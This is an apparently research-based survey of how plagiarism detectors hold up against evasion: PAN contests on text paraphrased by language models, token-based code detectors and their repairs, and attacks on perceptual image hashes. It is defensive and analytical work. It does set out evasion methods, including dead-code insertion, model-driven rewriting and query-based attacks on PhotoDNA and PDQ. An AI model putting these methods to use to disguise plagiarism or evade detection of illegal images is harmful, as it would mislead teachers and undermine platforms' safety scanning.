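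### PAN 2025: matching paraphrased paragraphs

The best recent evidence on rewriting by language models comes from PAN, a series of contests in which research teams test their software on a common dataset. PAN held plagiarism contests from 2009 to 2015 and revived them in 2025. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the new dataset.

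The organisers took 100,000 papers from the preprint site arXiv and paired each with the paper closest to it in meaning. They then replaced selected paragraphs in the second paper with reworded versions of similar paragraphs from the first. To choose the replacements, they weighted closeness in meaning at 50%, shared words at 40% and similar section titles at 10%. One of three models reworded the paragraphs for each pair: Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, or Mistral 7B.

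For 60% of the paragraphs, the instruction was simply to paraphrase. For another 30%, it was to restructure the text with as little shared wording as possible, and for the last 10%, it was to rephrase the text completely to fit the preceding paragraph. Each paper with plagiarism had 20% to 100% of its paragraphs replaced.

The final collection had 78,038 pairs. About 54,000 contained plagiarism and 5,000 were untouched. In the remaining 19,000, a model had reworded some paragraphs without copying anything from the other paper. The organisers included these pairs to penalise systems that merely recognise machine-written prose, because researchers can have legitimate reasons to use a language model.

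Each system received both papers and only had to match the copied paragraphs to their sources. Of the four teams that entered, three relied mainly on embeddings or similar measures of meaning. The fourth, jrluo, filtered sentence pairs by shared words and then used a neural network to judge them. The organisers added three embedding baselines and one from 2012 that looks for shared runs of words. They also ran every system except yukino, which had technical problems, on an older PAN collection. The paper's abstract dates this collection to 2015, but its results table labels it as the 2012 dataset.

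Recall here is the share of copied passages that a system finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Both columns count every passage equally, whatever its length.

| System | Recall / precision, 2025 data | Recall / precision, older data |
|---|---|---|
| Linq embeddings (baseline) | 0.83 / 0.45 | 0.42 / 0.44 |
| Qwen2 embeddings (baseline) | 0.54 / 0.18 | 0.38 / 0.02 |
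| Llama embeddings (baseline) | 0.40 / 0.14 | 0.19 / 0.02 |
| Shared word runs (2012 baseline) | 0.05 / 0.54 | 0.24 / 0.93 |
| yukino | 0.46 / 0.45 | Not run |
| foshan-university | 0.56 / 0.21 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| chi-zi-zhi-xin-dui | 0.32 / 0.51 | 0.02 / 0.08 |
| jrluo | 0.10 / 0.53 | 0.10 / 0.97 |

The word-run baseline found only 5% of the passages, which confirms that paraphrasing by language models destroys the matching word runs that shingles depend on. Linq, an embedding model designed for text retrieval, found 83%, but more than half of its detections were wrong, even though it had only two papers to compare.

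Qwen2 and Llama performed even worse, flagging a higher share of the honestly reworded paragraphs than of the plagiarised ones. Llama flagged the honest paragraphs at twice the rate. The organisers suspect that the collection's design contributed to this. Each pair consists of papers on closely related subjects, so even their original paragraphs have similar meanings.

On the older data, Linq's recall halved and two teams' systems found almost nothing. Some of this drop occurred because the older plagiarism could be as short as a sentence or less, while the embedding baselines compared whole paragraphs. Linq reported each real case about eight times on average. The results still show that high recall on one collection is poor evidence of robustness on another. The word-run baseline showed the opposite pattern, doing far better on the older collection than on the new one.

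Nearly all the systems found less plagiarism when the prompts asked for more thorough rewriting. The organisers were disappointed with the contest. Most scores on PlagDet, a measure that combines recall and precision, were below 0.6, whereas most entrants in 2014 had exceeded 0.8. In *Overview of PAN 2026*, Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) later called the 2025 design unrealistic because few plagiarists insert someone else's paragraphs into a genuine finished paper. They also thought simple embedding comparisons found the replaced paragraphs too easily.

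### PAN 2026: finding the sources of a generated paper

The next contest assumed a more plausible cheat, an author who wants a publishable paper with minimal effort and without detection. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models combine two to four real papers into a new one. Entrants had to find the sources among 100,000 articles. This tests candidate retrieval, and a source missed at that stage is usually never found.

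Four models wrote the papers: GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 27B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The sources in each set were related in topic but were not near-duplicates. Each model merged the first two sources, then merged the result with the third, and so on. It combined and shortened the abstracts before writing the full text, so that the paper would not read like a survey.

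The organisers selected 200 of the 898 usable papers, 50 for each model. They first removed the shortest. Two other language models then scored the rest on several criteria, including how many searchable traces of its sources each paper retained, and a third made the final choice. The organisers reasoned that a real cheat would also discard obviously poor output. But favouring papers with easily traced sources, which a cheat would be unlikely to do, probably made the test easier.

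The organisers therefore built a second set of 543 papers with no such selection. They gave GPT-OSS three sources at once, with little guidance except on length. On this set, they tested only the baselines and the entries whose teams had supplied working code.

The main measure, nDCG@10, rewards a system for placing the right sources near the top of its first ten results:

DCG@10 = Σ (2^rel − 1) / log₂(i + 1), for ranks i = 1 to 10

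Here rel is the importance of the document at rank i, or zero if that document is wrong. Dividing the total by the best possible total gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. In the selected set, when there are three or four sources, the one the model read last counts for more because it had the most influence on the final text. With three sources, a system that ranks this one first but misses the other two still scores 0.73. Many entries had clusters of results at exactly that value.

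Six teams submitted 26 runs. Recall@100 in the table is the share of sources that appear among the first 100 results.

| Method | nDCG@10, selected papers | Recall@100, selected | nDCG@10, unselected papers | Recall@100, unselected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLP: single sentences, words plus embeddings | 0.799 | 0.963 | Not run | Not run |
| ENGsTF: E5 embeddings plus BM25 | 0.585 | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.925 |
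| ENGsTF: E5 embeddings alone | 0.385 | 0.676 | 0.443 | 0.787 |
| FosuAI: BM25 on separate paragraphs | 0.626 | Top 10 only | 0.699 | Top 10 only |
| BM25 (baseline) | 0.553 | 0.782 | 0.477 | 0.734 |
| Linq embeddings (baseline) | 0.391 | 0.726 | 0.450 | 0.789 |
| Matching numbers (baseline) | 0.184 | 0.220 | 0.065 | 0.159 |

Team JLP won by searching for each sentence separately in both a word index and an embedding index, then combining the rankings. The team had also built 200 practice papers to tune the system. Single sentences worked better as queries than any longer passage, including the whole paper. This makes sense for a paper with several sources, since a sentence is more likely than a whole page to come from only one of them.

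The organisers had noticed that language models tend to keep numbers unchanged when they paraphrase, but the number-matching baseline did badly at identifying the source papers. Likely reasons are that common values appear in thousands of papers and that a merged paper drops many of its sources' results. Citations might be more distinctive, but the contest didn't test them because the generated papers ran from abstract to conclusion, with no separate reference list.

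### Why word matching beat embeddings

BM25, the word-matching baseline, scored 0.553 on the selected papers, against 0.391 for Linq, the best system of the year before. BM25 is a standard search formula:

score = Σ idf(t) · f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b·L/A))

The sum covers every word t in the suspicious paper. Here f is the number of times t occurs in a candidate source, L is that source's length, and A is the average length in the collection. The weight idf(t) is larger for words that few documents contain. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetitions stop adding to the score, and b controls how much length matters. Word order has no effect, so restructured sentences still match.

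Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute BM25's success to technical vocabulary. Most of the papers came from physics or computer science, where the name of a material or an algorithm often has no synonym. A model can leave such terms in place while rewriting everything around them, and a long paper contains enough of them to point to its source. This also explains why word matching failed in 2025 but worked in 2026, since the 2025 baseline matched only unbroken runs of words, while BM25 matches individual words.

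Linq's weakness probably comes from giving each paper a single position in a space of meanings. A paper merged from three sources may be close to all of them, but also to hundreds of other papers on the same subject. Linq's low precision in 2025 already suggested that it has trouble distinguishing copied text from related text. In a search of 100,000 articles, related papers push the true sources down the list.

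The selection of papers seems to have widened BM25's lead over Linq. On the unselected papers, BM25 scored 0.477 and Linq 0.450, and Linq found more of the sources within the first 100 results, 78.9% against 73.4%. Selection may not account for the whole change, because the two sets also differ in which models wrote the papers and how they read the sources, among other things. Still, a detector that passes its first 100 candidates to a more careful comparison might do better with Linq on papers like the unselected ones.

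The contest therefore doesn't show that word matching is generally better than embeddings. Combining them is safer, since each can find sources that the other misses. When team ENGsTF added BM25 to its E5 embeddings, its score rose from 0.385 to 0.585 on the selected papers and from 0.443 to 0.690 on the others. Searching for each paragraph separately also helps, even without embeddings. FosuAI did this using only BM25 and favoured sources that matched several paragraphs, which raised the score from the baseline's 0.553 to 0.626.

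These results apply to low-effort cheating. The models were told to paraphrase, but nobody checked their output against a detector and tried again, as an adaptive attacker would. An attacker who knew about BM25 could ask a model to replace or explain technical terms, although in physics this might make the paper worse or reveal the copying to an expert reader. The four models are also weaker than the best now available, but a more capable model doesn't necessarily make copying harder to trace. Systems generally scored higher on papers by GPT-OSS and Qwen than on those by the two smaller models, which lost more of the source material.

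The findings may not apply to essays in history or literature, where more of the words have synonyms. PAN had planned to add papers from medicine and the humanities, but the 2026 collection came entirely from arXiv.

### When a rewrite is no longer a copy

Greiner-Petter and colleagues kept the unselected papers out of the main contest partly because they were unsure whether all of them still contained enough traceable material to count as plagiarism. One of the 200 selected papers was also doubtful. It discussed digital health tools and mental well-being, while the two sources that the organisers describe were about turning stories into videos and a type of image-recognition network. Every system scored zero on it, apparently because the model had invented the content.

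A broader objection is that a thorough enough rewrite reuses only ideas, and scholars reuse ideas all the time. A detector that flags shared ideas will also flag honest work. Two papers on the same problem should have similar meanings, and the 2025 baselines showed how easily embedding-based detectors misclassify that similarity as copying.

But a plagiarist can take a finding or an argument as well as its wording. Although the last version of the sentence about nurses shares almost no phrasing with the first, it still misleads readers about who did the research if its author never surveyed any nurses and doesn't credit Okafor. A similarity score can't distinguish this from legitimate reuse of the idea, such as by an author who read Okafor, cited the paper and surveyed nurses in a different country.

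The objection therefore applies to only some rewrites. A generated paper that shares only a topic with its supposed source isn't plagiarism of that source, so a test shouldn't count it as a miss when a detector doesn't flag it. A paper that repeats the source's results or follows its reasoning step by step without credit is plagiarism, even if the two share no five-word sequence.

The organisers of the 2025 contest wanted future versions to examine citations, reused ideas and copied chains of reasoning, but the 2026 contest asked only for a ranked list of sources. For a heavily rewritten submission, this list gives a reviewer somewhere to start. The reviewer still has to compare the submission's findings and arguments with those in the listed sources and check whether the submitter credited them.

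## Source code: breaking up token matches and repairing them

Plagiarism detectors for source code discard names, comments and layout, so they ignore most of the changes a student would think of first. They compare the order of a program's building blocks, such as loops, assignments and function calls, and a submitter has to change that order to escape a match. Since 2020, researchers have measured how much automated tools can weaken detection this way and have developed several methods to repair the broken matches.

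### From a program to a row of tokens

Moss, JPlag and Dolos work in broadly the same way. Each parses a program, much as a compiler would, and turns it into a sequence of tokens. A token here is a label for a piece of code, not a word or part of a word as in a language model. Moss is a free web service whose source code is secret, and Dolos is a newer open-source tool that borrows from Moss and JPlag.

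In an example from Devore-McDonald and Berger, the C line `int hello = 0;` becomes five tokens: a type, a name, an equals sign, a number and a semicolon. The line `int total = 7;` gives the same five, because all names share one label and so do all numbers. JPlag's tokens are coarser, and one can stand for a whole variable declaration.

Almost every program contains loops and assignments, so one matching token is no evidence of copying. Detectors therefore count only runs of matching tokens that reach a minimum length. Choosing this minimum involves the same trade-off as choosing the length of a shingle.

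JPlag compares programs using greedy string tiling. It finds the longest run of tokens that two programs share, sets it aside and searches what remains, until no shared run reaches the minimum length. The similarity score is twice the number of matched tokens divided by the total number of tokens in the two programs. Because a run can match wherever it occurs, moving whole functions has little effect on the score. Moss also withstands this. When Devore-McDonald and Berger shuffled the functions in 30 student programs, Moss's scores mostly stayed the same and never fell below 85%.

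### Winnowing and its guarantee

Moss and Dolos compare fingerprints instead of searching for the longest matching run. Moss hashes every run of k consecutive tokens into a number, then selects some of these numbers by winnowing, which slides a window along the sequence and keeps the smallest number in each window. The window covers w = t − k + 1 numbers, where t is the shortest shared run that Moss is guaranteed to detect.

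The guarantee follows from the window's size. A run of t tokens contains t − k + 1 shorter runs of length k, which is one full window. Two programs that share the run also share that window and keep the same smallest number from it, so the detector finds the match. It never detects shared runs shorter than k tokens, and it detects those between k and t tokens only by chance.

Devore-McDonald and Berger give an example with two lines of C that declare a variable and return it. The lines have eight tokens, so with k = 3 there are six runs of three tokens, which they give the made-up hashes 30, 15, 56, 83, 71 and 10. With t = 5, each window covers three hashes, and the smallest hashes in the four windows are 15, 15, 56 and 10. Moss would store 15 once, along with 56 and 10.

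They then add an unused variable between the two lines. The run with hash 83 spanned both lines, so it disappears. The new line also adds new hashes, including 12, which is smaller than 56, so 56 is no longer the minimum in any window. The copy therefore loses that fingerprint, even though the three tokens that produced it are unchanged. Fingerprint 15 survives, as the guarantee requires, because the first line is still an unbroken run of five tokens.

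### Two edits, three fragments

Sağlam and colleagues illustrate the same weakness in JPlag with a short Java program that makes a list of numbers, joins them into a string with a loop, and prints the string. A copier adds an unused variable, `debug`, and replaces a loop over the list's positions with a loop over the items themselves. The program still prints the same thing.

| Tokens in the original | Tokens in the copy |
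|---|---|
| variable, call, variable | variable, call, variable |
| | variable |
| loop start, variable | loop start, variable |
| assignment | |
| assignment, loop end, call | assignment, loop end, call |

Each version has nine tokens, and eight of them still match in the same order. But the changes split these into fragments of three, two and three tokens. If the minimum match length is four, the detector ignores all three fragments, and the score falls from 100% to 0%.

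The example slightly simplifies the matching by dividing the tokens according to the lines of code they came from. A detector can't distinguish one variable declaration from another, so a search for the longest matching run would find a run of four tokens (variable, loop start, variable, assignment) and score the pair at 8/18, or 44%. With a minimum match length of five tokens, it would find nothing. Either way, changing two tokens lowers the similarity by far more than two tokens' worth, just as replacing every fifth word did in the 100-word passage.

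### Which edits reach the tokens

Sağlam and colleagues sort the edits that a plagiarist might make into five classes.

| Class | Examples | Effect on the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Renaming, new comments, different layout | None |
| Data | Changing a type, writing the same value another way | Usually none |
| Structural | Adding unused statements, reordering independent ones | Breaks up runs almost anywhere |
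| Complex | Replacing loops, splitting or merging functions | Larger, but only where the code allows the edit |
| Reimplementation | Swapping one sorting method for another, rewriting the whole program | Leaves few runs or none |

Lexical edits can still fool a person who glances at two programs, so a copier may make them anyway. Structural edits are the easiest to automate because an unused statement can go almost anywhere, while a loop can be replaced only where one exists. Any edit that changes the token sequence does so by adding, removing or moving tokens, so a repair can work on the tokens without recognising the edit.

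Recent measurements fit this ranking. Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, tested JPlag and Dolos at their default settings on Java programs from contests and introductory courses. They used an older scale with six levels of editing and measured how often a copied pair scores higher than an unrelated one, with guessing at 0.5. Both detectors scored at least 0.99 on changes to comments and layout. JPlag scored 0.74 and Dolos 0.84 on reorganised functions, and 0.65 and 0.79 on replaced loops and conditions. On rewritten decision logic, JPlag was close to guessing at 0.51, and Dolos scored 0.69.

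Some of this weakness comes from programs that look alike but were not plagiarised. Contestants often reuse the same template code, and removing it raised JPlag's overall figure on the contest programs from 0.78 to 0.93. On the introductory exercises, which were much shorter, JPlag scored only 0.56. JPlag was also used in labelling the contest collection, which may have favoured it there. The figures therefore depend heavily on the assignment, but both detectors got steadily worse as the edits went deeper.

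### Automated attacks

In 2020, Devore-McDonald and Berger tested their statement-inserting program, Mossad, on three short assignments in C. Moss scored the altered copies at 15% similarity to their originals on average, compared with 26% for the 250 most similar pairs of real student programs. Most honest pairs would score well below 26%, but a teacher who starts at the top of Moss's list would still reach many of them before an altered copy.

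Mossad could also make dozens of versions of one program, so a whole group of students could hand in the same solution. Graduate students training as teaching assistants found its output as readable as real student code. Devore-McDonald and Berger designed the attack for Moss, but it also worked on JPlag and Sherlock, which depend on unbroken runs too. They told the makers of all three detectors about the attack more than 120 days before publication.

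Cheers, Lin and Smith (2021) ran a wider test in *Evaluating the robustness of source code plagiarism detection tools*. They compared 11 detectors: five existing tools, including JPlag, and six simple ones they built to represent other methods. They applied up to 14 kinds of edit to copies of 575 programs, at 10% to 100% of the places where each edit was possible. With all 14 kinds applied everywhere possible, the copies' average score fell to 60% or less on every detector. JPlag and a similar tool, Plaggie, were the most robust overall, and small structural edits spread through the code lowered scores the most.

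Two of the simple detectors outperformed JPlag in some tests. One compared graphs of which statements depend on which. It scored copies about 10 points higher than JPlag when the five most damaging edits were applied everywhere, but lost that lead when the edits were a random mixture. The other counted the token changes needed to turn one program into another, so a small mismatch lowered its score only a little. It slightly outperformed JPlag under the heaviest editing. Later repairs to JPlag also follow dependencies and tolerate small gaps.

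Sağlam and Schmid measured the damage and two of the repairs most thoroughly. They used student programs from six assignments, four in Java and two in C++. The sets ranged from 18 to 626 programs, with average lengths from 85 to 1,529 lines. They removed known plagiarism, made their own copies, disguised them automatically, and ran more than four million comparisons.

Inserting dead code, which has no effect on what the program does, cut JPlag's median score for copied pairs to between 5% and 20%, depending on the assignment. For a tic-tac-toe program, the median copied pair scored 5.3%, while the median pair of unrelated programs scored 6.1%. A teacher who checked the highest-scoring pairs first would have done no better than one who picked pairs at random.

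Refactoring, which restructures code without changing its behaviour, lowered the median to between 14% and 35% in the four Java assignments. The largest programs, which implemented a board game, kept the highest scores. Sağlam and Schmid suggest that complex edits are harder to apply throughout a large program.

### Repair one program at a time: removing dead code

Mossad kept an added statement only if the compiler would remove it, to ensure that the program still worked. A detector can in principle remove any code that a compiler can recognise as useless, and Devore-McDonald and Berger suggested a partial defence based on this for compiled languages.

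Sağlam, Hahner and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscation-Resilient Software Plagiarism Detection with JPlag*, describe a version that works on tokens and needs no compiled program. They call it token sequence normalisation, and JPlag applies it to each program before comparing any pairs:

1. JPlag turns the program into tokens and records how each piece of code affects the others, for example by setting a variable that another piece reads.
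2. It builds a graph that links each token to the tokens it depends on.
3. It deletes tokens that contribute nothing to what the program does.
4. It writes out the remaining tokens in a fixed order that respects the links.

The last step undoes reordering. If a student swaps two statements that don't affect each other, both versions come out in the same order.

In the example with the two edits, normalisation removes `debug` because nothing uses it, but the change to the loop remains. If the other tokens keep their order, the two versions now share an opening run of six tokens, and the score rises to 12/17, or 71%.

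The researchers tested this on 27 Java programs, disguising copies by adding and reordering statements. JPlag, with its defences on, gave the copies a median score of 100%. Dolos gave them a median of 26.7% and Moss 7.5%, compared with 14.3% and 4.5% for unrelated programs. Dolos and Moss had no defence against these edits, so the difference reflects the value of the repair more than the quality of the underlying detectors. Ebrahim and Joy found that Dolos performed better overall than JPlag at default settings.

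Normalisation removes added code only if the code is useless and the detector can identify it as useless. No analysis can identify every piece of useless code. Normalisation also needs separate work for each programming language, because the detector has to analyse how that language's statements affect one another.

### Repair the comparison: rejoining broken matches

Subsequence match merging runs after the detector has compared two programs, and does not analyse what the code does. It uses all the matching fragments, including those below the minimum length. Sağlam and colleagues call two fragments neighbours if one follows the other in both programs with no other matching fragment between them. If the gap between neighbours is small, the method joins them and ignores the unmatched tokens in the gap. It repeats this until it can join nothing more, and only then discards the fragments that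 are still too short.

In the example, one extra token separates the fragments of three and two tokens. Joining them while ignoring that token gives a match of five, which exceeds the minimum of four. The ignored token no longer counts towards the length of the copy, so the score is 10/17, or 58.8%. The remaining fragment is also one token away. Once it is joined too, every token that still counts is matched, and the score is 100%.

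That score now means that the differences between the two token sequences were small enough to ignore, not that the sequences are identical, so a teacher still has to look at the code.

By default, the method joins fragments only if each has at least two tokens and the gap between them is at most six tokens. Sağlam and colleagues chose these values by trying many combinations on student assignments under several attacks, and they recommend adjusting them for each assignment. Allowing larger gaps or shorter fragments would undo more edits but also join more chance matches between independently written programs.

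To test the method on edits it wasn't designed for, the researchers changed a random 25% of a program's tokens, which left an average of only three unchanged tokens between altered ones. Merging still raised the median score of the copies by 30 to 44 percentage points. Because the tokens were altered directly, the resulting sequences might not correspond to any working program, but the results show that merging doesn't depend on a particular kind of edit.

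Merging depends on copied fragments staying close together and in the same order. An attacker can defeat it by leaving long gaps between the fragments, reordering them, or rewriting the code until hardly any are left to join.

### What the two repairs achieve

Sağlam and Schmid tested each repair alone and both together. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between JPlag's median score for copied pairs and its median for unrelated pairs. A bigger gap makes copies easier to find. Each range covers the assignments in that language.

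| Attack and language | JPlag alone | Normalisation | Merging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code, Java | −1 to 20 | 81 to 100 | 8 to 51 | 80 to 93 |
| Dead code, C++ | 7 to 10 | 26 to 34 | 26 to 27 | 61 to 62 |
| Refactoring, Java | 8 to 19 | 7 to 18 | 18 to 36 | 17 to 35 |
| GPT-4 rewriting, Java | 22 to 67 | 22 to 69 | 31 to 78 | 30 to 76 |
| GPT-4 rewriting, C++ | 10 to 29 | 7 to 24 | 10 to 37 | 7 to 36 |

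Normalisation nearly eliminates the effect of inserted dead code in Java, where the median copy scored at least 97%. In C++ it raised the median only to about 40%, and both repairs together raised it to 74%. The language may not explain the difference, because Sağlam and Schmid inserted the dead code with a different tool, Mossad, in C++. Even so, the C++ result is a reason not to assume that a repair that works in one language will work as well in another.

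Normalisation doesn't help against refactoring, because a refactored program has no dead code to remove. Merging helps, but many refactored copies still score in the same range as unrelated programs. Using both repairs can be slightly worse than merging alone. In one assignment, adding normalisation lowered the median score of refactored copies from 42% to 36%. Sağlam and Schmid still recommend both, because a teacher doesn't know which attack a student used, and the loss is small compared with the gain against dead code.

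### Nocte: putting every program into the same form

The third repair targets refactoring directly. *Same Same But Different* introduces Nocte, a program that rewrites every submission into a standard form before JPlag compares them. If one student uses a `for` loop and another an equivalent `while` loop, Nocte turns both into `while` loops.

Nocte first converts a program into a code property graph, which combines the program's grammatical structure, the order in which its parts run, and how they depend on one another. It then applies 14 rewrites that simplify specific patterns in the graph, repeating them until none of the patterns remain. Some delete empty methods and classes, some put a value back where a copier had moved it into a variable used only once, and others reverse an if-else whose condition someone has negated. Many have extra conditions meant to preserve the program's behavior.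 Nocte also removes dead code and puts independent statements in a fixed order. Finally, it turns the graph back into a sequence of tokens, and JPlag proceeds as usual.

Earlier researchers compared such graphs directly, but matching two large graphs is too slow for checking every pair of programs in a class. Nocte handles each program's graph only once, then compares the programs using JPlag's much faster token matching. On a laptop, it processed the board-game assignment, about 660,000 lines of code in total, in under ten minutes.

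Nocte produced a gap of 76 to 92 points between copied and unrelated pairs against refactoring in the four Java assignments, compared with 23 to 39 points for merging. It also performed as well as normalisation against dead code.

The refactoring result is close to a best case because the attack used only kinds of refactoring that Nocte has a rewrite for, although the researchers wrote the attack and the defence separately, with different software. A student or a tool could use other kinds. For example, none of the 14 rewrites covers Java's for-each loop, so Nocte would probably remove `debug` from the earlier example but leave the changed loop as it is. New rewrites are easy to add, but someone has to think of them first. The existing ones are for Java, and the researchers haven't tested how well they carry over to other languages.

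### Rewriting by language models

Language models make many kinds of change at once, and none of the repairs is well suited to that. Sağlam and Schmid gave GPT-4 student programs and 15 different requests to restructure them. Without any repair, the median similarity score of the copies ranged from 20% for one C++ assignment to 67% for one Java assignment. GPT-4 therefore disguised copies less reliably than inserting dead code did, and the scores depended more on the assignment than on the wording of the request.

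The repairs helped less against GPT-4's changes. Merging helped most, and its largest gain was in an assignment where it raised the median similarity score of copies from 55% to 74%. Scores were already high where GPT-4 had changed little, and there were few nearby fragments left to join where it had changed a lot. In the C++ assignment where GPT-4 disguised copies best, using both repairs narrowed the gap between copied and unrelated pairs from 10 points to 7.

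Nocte made almost no difference on programs that GPT-4 had altered. *Same Same But Different* reports that GPT-4 had changed loops in ways Nocte's rewrites didn't cover, replaced algorithms, and used library functions in place of the original code. More rewrites could handle the loops, but the other changes are partial reimplementations, which Nocte isn't designed to reverse.

These experiments probably understate the problem today, because GPT-4 was far weaker than current models, such as the one that rewrote chardet. No one has tested any of the three repairs against models that strong, and their results against GPT-4 give little reason to expect them to work.

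The repairs also make programs that a model writes from scratch look more alike. Using Nocte and merging together raised the median similarity between pairs of tic-tac-toe programs written by GPT-4 to 29%, about 20 percentage points above the median for pairs of human-written programs.

### The cost to honest students

Any method that ignores differences between programs will also ignore some between programs written independently. In Sağlam and Schmid's tests, normalisation barely changed the median scores of unrelated pairs (−1.2 to +0.3 percentage points), but merging raised them by 0.8 to 6.6 points, and both together by 0.9 to 6.8. The median rose most, from 0% to almost 7%, in the assignment with the shortest programs. Students have fewer ways to differ in a short program, and merging removes some of the differences that remain.

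Nocte had a larger effect in the two biggest classes. A random score for an unrelated board-game pair with Nocte is higher than a random score without it about 62% of the time. The figure is about 54% for merging and 51% for normalisation. Adding merging to Nocte increased the effect in the tic-tac-toe class.

The researchers consider these increases too small to matter in practice. That is reasonable for a typical pair, since the repairs raised the scores of copies far more under the attacks they handle well. But teachers check the highest-scoring pairs, and the few honest pairs among them barely affect a median. A class of 626 students has 195,625 pairs. If a repair raised the scores of one in a thousand of them enough to attract attention, the teacher would have nearly 200 more pairs to check. Before relying on a repair, a department could run it on old assignments with no known copying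 and see which pairs score highest.

A repair should also leave the evidence readable. Nocte changes only the detector's internal version of a program, so the teacher can still see which lines of the original submissions match. Some other methods convert the compiled program back into source code before comparing it, which also reduces differences but would hide the odd habits and mistakes that can show where a program came from.

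### Programs that only behave alike

Two programs are semantic clones if they do the same thing in different ways. A thorough enough reimplementation of a classmate's program is a semantic clone of it, and no token-based repair will link it to the original.

Some experimental tools try to detect clones by comparing what programs do when they run, recording their function calls or the values they store in memory. Unusual behaviour of this kind could be good evidence that commercial software was stolen. In a classroom, however, independent solutions to the same assignment are also semantic clones, as Sağlam and Schmid point out.

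Comparing meaning with a neural network has the same problem, and it may also give the teacher a high score without any matching lines to show a student. *Same Same But Different* lists this lack of explanation as an obstacle to using AI in detectors, along with false accusations and the shortage of real student data for training.

Like a detector, a person comparing the two programs may be unable to tell a careful reimplementation from independent work. As with a heavily rewritten essay, the student may have taken only the general approach, and whether that is allowed depends on the rules of the course. If a language model did the rewriting, the result could look exactly the same, and the detector couldn't distinguish it from the student's own rewriting.

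## Images and files: pushing a similarity hash past its threshold

An image has far more places for small changes than an essay or a program does. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values, and a viewer may notice nothing if every one changes slightly. Malware and other files also contain many bytes that can change without affecting what the file does. Detectors for both images and files compare fingerprints known as similarity hashes, so a submitter has to change the copy just enough to push its hash past the threshold distance from the original's.

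### The matching rule

For a reference image r and a submission q, the detector computes the perceptual hashes f(r) and f(q) and applies one rule:

flag the pair if s(f(r), f(q)) ≥ τ

Here s is the similarity score and τ is the matching threshold. For hashes made of bits, s is usually the share of bits that agree. PDQ, which Meta released in 2019, produces 256 bits, so a threshold of 80% tolerates 51 differing bits, and a copy that differs in 52 goes undetected. Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network to produce 96 bits. Microsoft's PhotoDNA produces 144 numbers, and a detector adds up the differences between two images' numbers, so a smaller total means a closer match. Platforms use PDQ and PhotoDNA to find known illegal images, including child sexual abuse material, so evasion can do far more harm than it can in a classroom.

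Citing earlier work, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, report that many ordinary edits change less than 10% of a hash's bits, while most pairs of different images differ in more than 30%. A sensible threshold lies between those figures. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023), in *Squint Hard Enough*, set their threshold by comparing 157 different photographs. The closest two differed in 92 of PDQ's 256 bits, so the researchers counted any pair within 90 bits as a match. This makes evasion hard, because more than a third of the bits in a copy's hash have to change. But 157 photographs is a very small sample compared with the billions of images that platforms scan each year, and a platform that used the same threshold would probably see many false matches.

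### Why a small chosen change can move a hash so far

Many bits in a perceptual hash record which of two quantities is larger. Suppose one bit is 1 if the left half of a picture is brighter on average than the right half. The picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255, and the left half is brighter by an average of 0.5.

Heavy compression might change each pixel by about ten steps, some up and some down. These errors largely cancel over 5,000 pixels, so the difference between the two halves typically moves by only about 0.2 steps, and the bit stays the same. A submitter who knows how the bit works could darken every pixel on the left by one step, about a tenth of the change from compression. That would make the left half darker than the right and flip the bit.

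A real hash has dozens or hundreds of bits, and the submitter has to flip a good share of them at once, but the same principle applies. The submitter chooses changes that all move the hash towards the threshold, whereas compression errors have no consistent direction. Compression also removes mostly fine detail, which many perceptual hashes discard anyway.

However, compression sometimes causes many missed matches. When Prokos and colleagues tested compressed versions of their photographs, PDQ's recall fell to between 34% and 54%, depending on the level of compression, and PhotoDNA's to between 34% and 43%. These results are surprisingly poor if ordinary edits usually change few bits, and they suggest that some submitters may not need a sophisticated attack to evade detection.

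Hashes that use neural networks have an extra weakness. Anyone who has the network can calculate how its output responds to small changes in an image, using the same kind of calculation that trained it. The result, called the gradient, shows whether to raise or lower each colour value. Parts of the output of PDQ and PhotoDNA jump instead of varying smoothly, so an attacker has to estimate the direction from many trial comparisons.

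### How much depends on access

Madden and colleagues tested only black-box attacks because companies often keep their hashes secret. They used 100 images and allowed up to 3,000 queries in the first step of each attack and 2,000 in the second. An attack succeeded if it changed at least 30% of the hash while keeping the image within a set distance of the original.

No attack evaded PDQ more than 1% of the time. The best ones evaded NeuralHash 28% of the time and PhotoDNA 92%. The researchers also tried targeted attacks, which aim to make an image match one particular other image, and none got within 10% of the target's bits. (Later work, *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, did find black-box collisions in NeuralHash and PhotoDNA.)

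Madden and colleagues conclude that all three hashes are notably robust, which is hard to reconcile with their own figure of 92% for PhotoDNA. Their result for PDQ also depends on their limit of 5,000 queries, which they set partly because their software was slow. They cite an earlier attack that evaded PDQ 73% of the time with up to eight million queries. PDQ's code is public, so an attacker can run it privately as often as time allows. The limit is realistic only if the owner controls every copy of the hash, and copies can leak. Prokos and colleagues studied PhotoDNA using what appears to be a genuine copy leaked in 2021.

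Their attack on PhotoDNA needed to know only whether two images matched. In less than an hour, it altered a photograph of a boat so that its hash was beyond the threshold but the image still looked like the original. They also produced a version whose hash was more than twice as far away, with somewhat more visible damage. They give examples of evasion but no success rate, so their result is consistent with the 92% but can't confirm it. Most of their paper is about making innocent images match.

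In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked eight learned hashes, including NeuralHash and two networks that imitate PDQ and PhotoDNA, using 300 image pairs for each. White-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the hash, succeeded 98.6% of the time on average, compared with 20.6% for black-box attacks limited to 1,500 queries.

| Hash attacked | Attacker's access | Successful evasions |
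|---|---|---|
| PDQ | Up to 5,000 queries | At most 1% |
| PDQ | Up to 8 million queries | 73% |
| NeuralHash | Up to 5,000 queries | Up to 28% |
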